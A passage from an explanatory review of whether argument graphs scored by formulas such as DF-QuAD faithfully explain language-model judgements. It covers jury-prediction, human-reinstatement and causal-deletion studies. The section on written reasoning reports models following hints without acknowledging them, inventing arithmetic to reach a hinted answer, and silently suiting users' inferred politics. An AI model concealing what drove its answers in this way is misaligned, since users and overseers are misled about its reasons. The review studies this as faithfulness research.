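A language model can also judge a debate without a graph. If its judgements matched the formula's, the graph might serve as an explanation of them. Sanayei and colleagues tested for such a match on NoDE's hand-drawn graphs, using QuAD, the forerunner of DF-QuAD. They gave four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B) only the numbered arguments, in their original order and without the arrows, and asked them to rank the arguments from strongest to weakest. They then compared each ranking with QuAD's.

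The table gives the average Spearman's rank correlation, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no correlation and −1 means the reverse order. The "worked examples" prompt included three other debates with their attacks and supports listed. It also required the model to write out the attacks and supports it found, and the last column gives the F1 score for recovering the original ones.

| Debates | Arguments | Plain prompt | Worked examples | F1 for arrows |
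|---|---|---|---|---|
| DebatePedia | 13 on average | 0.11 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 1 | 39 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 2 | 33 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act 3 | 11 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

With a plain prompt, the models' rankings correlated only weakly with QuAD's. They came closer when the prompt included worked examples of how to trace attacks and supports, especially in shorter debates. The examples came from DebatePedia, which may have made that dataset's debates easier. With worked examples, GPT-4o reached the highest correlation of the four models, 0.54 on DebatePedia, but it still ordered many arguments differently from QuAD.

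The improvement shows only that instructions can bring a model's judgments closer to the formula's. To explain an ordinary language-model judge, the formula would have to describe how the model judges without those instructions. The plain prompt is the better test of that, and agreement under it was close to zero.

Sanayei and colleagues also shuffled the arguments while keeping every relation intact. This cannot change QuAD's ranking, but it changed Llama 3 70B's. With worked examples in the prompt, the correlation between the model's ranking and QuAD's fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on *Twelve Angry Men*. The model was evidently using the flow of the conversation, which QuAD does not take into account. With a plain prompt, the models' rankings also matched QuAD's more closely for short arguments than for most longer ones.

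None of this shows that the models judged badly, because they were compared with a formula rather than a person. Every argument started at 0.5, and any argument that nobody answered or backed stayed there regardless of its quality. Starting every argument at 0.5 in the carbon tax graph would leave all three tied at that value, so a judge with a sensible preference among them would get no credit for it.

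Sanayei and colleagues justify QuAD partly by citing the experiment by Vesic and colleagues as evidence that QuAD's principles align closely with human judgement. But students in that experiment who saw only text usually broke the anonymity principle, and the language models also saw only text.

The newest model in the study was DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from early 2025. It matched the best of the others on *Twelve Angry Men* but did worse than all of them on DebatePedia, partly because its output often didn't follow the required format. Nobody seems to have repeated the test with later models. Later models label relations much more accurately, so they might recover the graphs better, but they could also have better reason to disagree with a ranking that ignores what the arguments say.

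### Predicting a jury's decision

Tournament juries come closest to measuring who argued better. In *Automatic Debate Evaluation with Argumentation Semantics and Natural Language Argument Graph Networks*, Ruiz-Dolz, Heras and García-Fornes used 29 debates from a Catalan university tournament, each about 4,800 words. Annotators had already drawn the argument graphs by hand, so extraction errors by a language model could not affect the result.

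The researchers merged statements that belonged to the same line of reasoning into one argument and kept the conflicts as attacks. They then found sets of acceptable arguments in two ways. The "preferred" method takes the largest sets that defend all their members, as Dung's rules require. The "naïve" method requires only that no member attack another. To test the semantics directly, they declared the side with more accepted arguments the winner.

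They also built a hybrid, in which a neural network predicted the winner from the text of the accepted arguments. They trained it on 23 debates and tested it on six. The scores are F1, weighted by how often each side won and averaged over three runs.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.55 |
| Preferred semantics alone | 0.53 |
| Naïve semantics alone | 0.48 |
| Neural network on the original graph | 0.33 |
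| Neural network on the transcript | 0.33 |
| Hybrid with preferred semantics | 0.52 |
| Hybrid with naïve semantics | 0.64 |

Counting accepted arguments predicted the juries' verdicts no better than guessing. Juries also consider things the graph leaves out, such as fluency, so perfect agreement was unlikely, but a method that captured the quality of the reasoning should have beaten chance. However, the semantics used to decide which arguments were accepted don't include base scores or supports, and nobody seems to have run DF-QuAD, which uses both, on the same debates.

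The hybrid's score of 0.64 is weak evidence for combining the two approaches, because with six test debates, one or two results could account for its lead over guessing. Oddly, the less demanding semantics did better. Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues offer a plausible reason: it produced 471 acceptable sets from the 29 debates, while the stricter one produced 32, so the network had far more examples to learn from. If so, the semantics helped mainly by increasing the amount of training data. The hybrid's explanation is also incomplete. The graph determines which arguments the network reads, but the network picks the winner, so the graph is not faithful to the verdict in the way an ArgLLM's graph is.

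*Debatrix* (2024) later tested a language-model judge on a machine translation of 25 debates from the same tournament. Its developers warn against comparing their results directly with the earlier ones, which come from only six debates. All 29 debates in the tournament share one motion, so neither system's results show how it would do on another topic.

Online votes give a larger but noisier record. On debate.org, judges or voters chose the winner, and they may have favored a side they already agreed with. *Sequence Graph Network for Online Debate Analysis* (2024) found that neural networks that processed these debates turn by turn predicted winners better than those that used only a graph. In its proposed system, removing the links between arguments and counter-arguments hurt performance more than removing either of the other kinds of link. Both attacks and the order of the speeches therefore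 seem to matter to voters. DF-QuAD does not account for order, so it gives the same result whether the other side had an hour to answer an objection or the objection came in the last minute.

### How people respond to attack and defence

When the computed verdict on a full debate differs from the audience's, the cause is hard to trace because so many influences are involved. Psychologists have therefore tested smaller pieces of the theory, starting with defence. In *Behavioral Experiments for Assessing the Abstract Argumentation Semantics of Reinstatement*, Rahwan, Madakkatel and colleagues (2010) asked 20 people in Dubai to rate conclusions from 1 (certainly false) to 7 (certainly true). In one example, argument A is that Mary does not limit her phone use and so has a large bill. Argument B is that she has a speech disorder and so does limit it. Argument C is that she is a singer and so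 has no speech disorder.

Across six such examples, average confidence in A's conclusion started at 5.9, fell to 4.0 after B and recovered to 5.2 after C. Dung's rules predict the fall, but they also predict a full recovery. DF-QuAD matches the general pattern because it predicts a partial recovery unless the defender has a strength of 1.

It is less accurate about the amounts. A separate group rated B's conclusion 5.1 on its own and 4.1 after C attacked it. The table shows all these ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1, with the ratings for B used as inputs to DF-QuAD.

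| Stage | People's confidence in A | DF-QuAD |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| B attacks A | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| C attacks B | 0.70 | 0.39 |

The comparison is rough because confidence in a conclusion differs from the strength of an argument. Someone who learns that Mary limits her phone use loses a reason to expect a large bill and is left unsure about its size. A rating of 4 on the original scale expressed this uncertainty, as it meant "as false as true". DF-QuAD has no neutral value at which attacks stop lowering an argument's strength, so a strong enough attack reduces it to 0. If a system scored the claim that Mary has a large bill at 0.39 and rejected it for falling below 0.5, it would be treating a weakened argument as evidence that the bill is small.

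Bezou Vrakatseli, Prakken and Janssen repeated the experiment in *New Experiments on Reinstatement and Gradual Acceptability of Arguments*, with 103 people completing it. Confidence again recovered only partly, starting at 5.61 and ending at 5.21. Presenting all three arguments at once did not significantly change the final rating. They doubt that the result supports formulas that lower an argument's acceptability merely because it has been attacked, since participants may have pictured a different graph. If B's premise that Mary has a speech disorder also counts against C's conclusion that she has none, then B and C attack each other, and A is no longer accepted under Dung's grounded approach.

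Polberg and Hunter found direct evidence of this problem. They showed people dialogues in five stages and asked them how the statements were related and how far they agreed with them. People often saw relations that the researchers had not intended, and relied on their own knowledge, which they did not always disclose. Correct new information did not necessarily change their beliefs. People watching the carbon tax debate would likewise judge it partly by their own energy bills and opinions of politicians, which the transcript would not include.

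Cramer and Guillaume's *Technical report of "Empirical Study on Human Evaluation of Complex Argumentation Frameworks"* keeps such knowledge out by using arguments set on an imaginary island, where islanders accuse each other of lying about buried treasure. The 61 students saw a graph alongside the text and discussed each case in small groups before giving a final answer of accept, reject or undecided. Dung's grounded approach matched 75 per cent of their answers, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. CF2, a semantics that treats loops of attacks differently, did equally well.

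That is the best agreement between people and a semantics in any of these studies, but it arose partly because the grounded approach left 48 of the 60 arguments undecided. A student who ticked "undecided" at any sign of conflict would match it most of the time. Of the 49 students who answered consistently, 22 never departed from the grounded answer in a way that made sense under the theory's rules, and Cramer and Guillaume think they were using this shortcut. For the other 27, CF2 was the better predictor, at 80 per cent against 73. Even this agreement came only after the researchers had supplied the graph, removed all outside knowledge and told the students whom to trust by default.

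### Whether the formula or the judge should give way

Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues argue that formal semantics are meant to describe which arguments stand, given how the arguments relate, and not to model persuasion. On this view, the poor results on ChangeMyView don't count against a semantics, just as people's poor reasoning about probabilities doesn't show that probability theory is wrong.

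An argument's persuasiveness can differ from its quality. de Wynter and Yuan (2026), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, had people debate informally with language models. The models swayed their opponents and audiences, yet could not show that they understood the quality of the arguments or whether supporting premises were present. People were more critical when they knew or suspected that an AI was involved. A formula that perfectly predicted those audiences' judgments would therefore be a poor guide to who had argued well.

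But probability theory has an independent justification, and these formulas mostly lack one. Bezou Vrakatseli and colleagues looked for a defence of the principle that fewer attackers is better, and found only appeals to experiments and a claim that it is "natural". DF-QuAD's way of combining attackers also needs a defence, since quadratic energy combines them differently and sometimes reverses the verdict. Until someone gives a reason to prefer one formula, a designer can't answer a jury that disagrees with the verdict by saying the formula is the proper standard.

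Factual claims with an answer key offer a firmer test, which is why much of the evidence for argumentative systems comes from them. But a model can reach the same verdict as an expert for different reasons. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave three models 84 false claims, each of which misrepresented a real scientific study. With the full study and detailed instructions, GPT-5 called the claims incorrect 75 per cent of the time, but it reached that verdict by an expert's reasoning for only 32 per cent of them. Its other reasons were often sound. Language models and one of the researchers checked the 158 separate lines of reasoning it gave and accepted 82 per cent, though only 19 per cent matched an expert's.

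The same could happen with a debate. A formula might pick the jury's winner every time because the stronger team usually makes more points, even if the jury based its decision on one strong reply. The graph would then match the jury's decisions without explaining them. Comparing the arguments that are decisive in the graph with the ones the jurors name would reveal this. Such a study should also report how often jurors agree with one another, because if a formula's verdicts differ from a jury's no more often than a second jury's would, the formula is about as accurate as anyone could expect.

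## Do the stated arguments cause the model's output?

Suppose a user deletes the revenue point from the carbon tax graph and reruns DF-QuAD, and the greens now lose. This shows that DF-QuAD's verdict depended on that point, but not why the language model scored it 0.8, because the model didn't run again. Finding out why would require changing the model's input or internal state and checking whether its arguments and scores change.

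Only changing the model's input gives evidence about whether the graph is faithful to the model, because it tests what the model depends on. If an argument is deleted from the graph instead, the result shows only what the formula depends on. The two experiments are easy to confuse because both change something and observe the effect, and researchers call both causal.

### Deleting an argument and recomputing

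*ARGORA* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs the deletion experiment automatically. Several copies of a language model act as experts on a question, and each proposes an answer. The experts then give reasons for or against every answer, review one another's reasons and reply to attacks on their own reasons. A program discards near-duplicate arguments. Another copy of the model, the orchestrator, marks each argument for relevance, evidence and logic, and the average of the three marks is the argument's base score. Each answer is the root of its own tree of arguments, and the system chooses the answer with the highest final strength under DF-QuAD.

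Jin and colleagues treat each tree as a structural causal model, a set of equations that each calculate one variable from its causes. The variables are the arguments' strengths, and the equations are DF-QuAD's. To measure an argument's effect, they delete its arrow, recompute the root's strength and subtract the new strength from the old one.

The table applies this to the carbon tax graph that includes the reply about returning the money to households.

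| Argument deleted | Claim's final strength | Effect of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | |
| Revenue | 0.49 | +0.36 |
| Costs, along with the reply to it | 0.94 | −0.09 |
| The reply only | 0.76 | +0.09 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the point about revenue is the only one whose deletion reverses the verdict, so a conservative who wants to win should attack that point. This would be hard to learn from a chain of thought.

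The individual effects don't sum to the combined effect, as Jin and colleagues point out. Here they total 0.36, although the three arguments together raised the claim's strength by only 0.15, from 0.70 to 0.85. Deleting one argument at a time can also miss important ones. If two attackers each have a strength of 1, deleting either one changes nothing while the other remains, so both appear irrelevant. For graphs like Dung's, *Beyond But-for Test* (2026) defines a more flexible intervention that fixes the labels of one or more arguments and leaves the rules for the others unchanged.

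Jin and colleagues say their method traces influence within the decision mechanism the graph specifies. The base scores are inputs to that mechanism, so their causes lie outside it. Deleting an argument also doesn't show how the discussion would have gone without it. If an expert had never raised a point, the others might have raised it themselves or said something quite different.

### How often the arguments changed the answer

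Freedman and colleagues' accuracy figures did not show how often an ArgLLM's arguments changed a verdict. Jin and colleagues counted this for ARGORA by comparing the final winner with the answer that had the highest base score before DF-QuAD counted any arguments. They used three copies of GPT-4o mini as the experts and tested them on 2,454 questions from seven sets, on subjects such as medicine, graduate-level science and murder mysteries.

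On the 635 questions where the experts disagreed, the arguments changed 84 wrong answers to right ones and 56 right answers to wrong ones. Chance would produce an imbalance that large only about one time in a hundred, so the arguments probably helped overall. With GPT-5 mini and five experts, on five of the sets, the arguments corrected 75 answers and made 52 right answers wrong.

A simpler way to use three copies of a model is to take a majority vote on their answers. With a similar prompt, voting scored lower than ARGORA on five of the seven sets, the same on one and slightly higher on one. The largest gap was on questions about common misconceptions, where ARGORA scored 88.2 per cent and voting 82.4.

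Starting every argument at 0.5 instead of using the orchestrator's scores reduced ARGORA's accuracy by only about 1.4 points on average. Most of the useful information therefore seems to have come from which arguments the experts made and whether they agreed with one another. The deletion experiment can show how much an expert's disagreement mattered, but not why the expert disagreed.

### Changing the graph to match a judge

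ARGORA also has the orchestrator judge the answers directly, from the experts' answers and a shortened transcript of the discussion, without the graph or its scores. If this judge prefers a different answer, the program looks for a single arrow whose deletion would make the judge's favourite win. Where several deletions would work, it picks the one with the lowest value of

**mismatch with the judge + 0.05 × average change in the arguments' strengths**

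The mismatch measures how far the graph's relative scores for the answers are from the judge's. The program makes the deletion only if this total is lower than with the graph unchanged, and only if the judge's confidence in its top answer is at least as high as the confidence implied by the graph's scores for their top answer.

The graph and the judge gave different answers to 136 of the 2,454 questions. With the confidence rule, the deletions corrected three answers and made one correct answer wrong. Without it, they corrected 11 and made 19 wrong. The rule worked by blocking nearly all the changes, and four questions are too few to show that the remaining changes help.

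The corrected graph fits the judge's decision but doesn't explain it. Suppose we adapt the method to a single claim, and a judge rejects the emissions claim because they think the objection about costs deserves far more than 0.6. Deleting the point about revenue is the only deletion that takes the claim below 0.5, so the program makes it. The corrected graph then shows the claim losing for lack of support, although the judge didn't dispute the support. The program would make the same deletion if the judge had rejected the claim only because they disliked the greens' speaker. As with Latent Debate's agreement scores, a match between answers doesn't show that the reasons match.

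Jin and colleagues acknowledge that forcing agreement could undermine the causal structure that makes the system interpretable. ARGORA's report to the user records whether the program overrode the graph and which arrow it deleted, so a reader can see when the verdict came from a judge whose reasons are unknown. A reader who had only the corrected graph could recompute the verdict and still be wrong about where it came from.

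### What models leave out of their written reasoning

Most experiments on the model itself study chain of thought. Researchers add a cue to the prompt, then check whether the answer changes and whether the written reasoning mentions the cue.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work. In the best-known early experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice example questions in which the correct option was always in the same position. On new questions, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent. The models' stated reasoning supported the wrong answers and never mentioned the pattern.

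In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models prompts that contained a suggested answer. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39 per cent. Barez and colleagues cite other researchers who warn that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness. They also describe a case in which Lindsey and colleagues examined a model's internal activity as it solved a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. They found that the model worked backwards from 4 and invented arithmetic to reach it.

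Newer reasoning models write a long private draft before the answer that users see, and the draft often includes influences that the answer omits. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models questions with misleading hints and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint. In 11.8 per cent of them, neither the draft nor the answer acknowledged the hint. Someone who read only the answers would have missed more than half of the hints' influence. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0 per cent of its drafts and in none of its answers. The figures for answers matter more here, because an argument graph is part of what the user sees.

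A speaker's party is a subtler cue than a suggested answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested cues of this sort by asking 15 models about matters such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Some prompts summarised the user's politics, while others contained raw material, such as emails, from which a model could infer them. All 15 models were less likely to record that they had decided to suit the user when they had to infer the user's preference. A debate transcript is also raw material, so an analyser might well be influenced by a speaker's politics without recording that influence.

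Their figures don't prove that the cues caused the answers, though. Answers matched the user's preference 43 to 58 per cent of the time, depending on the type of cue. Every scenario appeared with both preferences, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would have matched the preference half the time. Gema and colleagues reduced this problem by counting only cases in which the model took no firm position without the cue, but some matches may still be coincidences.

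*Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) describes the nearest parallel to a debate, a hiring experiment by Matton and colleagues. Language models chose between two candidates for a nursing job. They consistently favoured the woman and cited her qualifications, never her gender. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders, the models still favoured the woman.

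### What changes when a formula draws the conclusion

A model that leaves a candidate's gender out of its stated reasons could also leave a speaker's party out of an argument graph, since the same kind of network generates both. The graph's format may make the omission more likely, because it holds arguments and numbers but has no obvious place to record that a speaker's party affected a score.

These results don't automatically transfer to DF-QuAD, because a language model that writes a chain of thought also chooses the answer, and it can choose one that its reasoning doesn't support. Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct figure of 13 in the next step without comment. DF-QuAD can't do this because its formula always uses the scores the network enters.

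How much the written steps matter also varies in chain of thought. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning and finds that their effect on what follows depends on how hard the task is. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) gives the small model Qwen3-1.7B a cue and finds that, in most cases, no single reasoning step has much effect on the answer. In an argument graph, the formula determines how much each argument affects the output, and the deletion experiment measures that effect exactly.

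Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought, three of which are relevant here: the steps must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, and the reasoning must disclose every critical cause. If the conclusion is the verdict, DF-QuAD guarantees that it depends on the arguments, and an argument fails to matter only in special cases. But nothing guarantees that the graph discloses every critical cause. For example, a hint that an expert rejects the claim could lead the network to lower the score of every supporting argument, and the graph would show the low scores but not the hint.

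Comparisons of chain of thought with argument graphs often hold the two to different standards. Dejl and colleagues, for example, cite Anthropic's hint experiment as evidence that chain of thought is unfaithful, and contrast this with argument graphs, which are faithful by construction. The experiment tests whether a model discloses what influenced it, while the graphs' guarantee of faithfulness covers only the step from graph to verdict. A fair comparison would put the graphs through the hint experiment as well.

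### Swapping the speakers

Nobody seems to have published such an experiment on an argument graph. The closest results are partial. The Imperial group found that rewording an argument changed its base score, and Sanayei and colleagues found that shuffling a debate changed how a model ranked its arguments. Nowak and colleagues list as future work a test of how faithful Glassbox's maps are under small changes to the input.

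A workable version of the test would change something that the graph doesn't include. Researchers would swap the speakers' names and parties in a set of debates, leaving the speeches unchanged except to remove phrases that give a speaker away, such as "we conservatives". In a second version, they would change the order of the speeches, moving only those that don't answer one another.

They would also need to run each version many times, because a model's output varies. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) offers a good template. Its system finds odd behaviour in a language model, edits the prompt and collects 30 responses to each version. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread a line of code in 26 of 30 responses. After the system renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30. This is strong evidence that the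 names caused the error, whatever reasons the model might have given.

In the debate experiment, the researchers would first give the model the transcript and a fixed list of arguments, so it only has to label and score them. Any change in the scores or arrows would then come from the names or the order. They could then run the whole system to see whether the swap also affects which arguments it finds.

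The numbers in the next table are invented. They are averages over 30 runs on the three-argument carbon tax debate. Every run starts the claim at a neutral 0.5 and uses the same arrows. In the swapped version, the greens' speaker makes the point about costs and the conservatives' speaker makes the one about revenue.

| Invented results | Original | Original, run again | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
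| Score for costs | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Score for revenue | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Claim's final strength | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.45 |
| Verdict | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

Rerunning the original changes each score by 0.01, while swapping the names changes each by 0.15 and reverses the verdict. A difference of 0.15 in a single run could be noise. But if scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.11, as they did when the Imperial group reworded arguments, the difference between two 30-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.03.

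Deleting arguments would not have revealed this influence, because the speaker's name isn't in the graph and so can't be deleted. In the swapped version, deleting the point about costs raises the claim from 0.45 to about 0.83, so the deletion experiment correctly identifies that point as the reason the claim failed.

The change might be reasonable. An admission that a carbon tax raises costs is arguably more credible from a green than from a conservative, because the green is conceding a point against her own side. If the output changed for that reason, a faithful graph would include the reason as an argument. Researchers should therefore check each graph for an argument that accounts for the change before they count it as hidden influence.

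### Reading the results

The experiment would need a set of debates, because the result from a single debate could be due to chance. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that rerunning 20 debates changes 3 per cent of the arrows and one verdict, while swapping the names changes 11 per cent of the arrows and six verdicts. If no argument in the graphs mentions the speakers, this would be good evidence that the graphs are not faithful to the model. The evidence would be even stronger if the scores consistently favoured one party.

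If the swap instead changed 4 per cent of the arrows and one verdict, the graphs would pass, but only on the influence of names. The model could still be marking speakers down for hedging or for using short sentences, and each such influence needs its own test.

A model that scored every argument 0.7 would also pass, because no swap would change its scores. The researchers should also make changes that ought to matter, for instance by having the greens' speaker admit that only a tenth of the revenue would go to renewable energy. If her point keeps its score of 0.8, the score doesn't reflect the strength of what she said. McMillan and colleagues combine both checks by correlating how much each factor affects a model's answer with how much weight it has in the model's explanation. A perfect score is 1. GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.61 on questions about social stereotypes but only 0.17 on medical questions,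 though both figures are rough because each set had only 20 questions.

The result also depends on what each part of the system receives as input. The scoring prompt in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* contains only the argument and the claim, so a speaker's name can't affect the score unless it appears in the argument's text. The prompt that Alfano and colleagues use to label relations does name the speakers, so swapping the names could change the arrows. Their system also draws arrows only from later arguments to earlier ones, so changing the order of the speeches would reverse some arrows because of this published rule rather than a hidden influence.

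Hiding the names from the network is therefore a simple precaution, and probably a better one than asking the network to report their influence. When Gema and colleagues instructed models to give the source of each piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer, the instruction didn't reliably make the reasoning more open, and with some models the reasoning omitted more of the influence. However, a system can't recognise a concession without information about who is speaking.

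If the swap did reveal an influence, researchers with access to the model's weights could try to trace it by altering internal states and checking whether the scores change. Reading those states without altering them may not be enough. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI agent three tools that describe a model's internal activity, and none of them helped it predict which edits to a prompt would change the model's behaviour any better than it could from the transcript alone.
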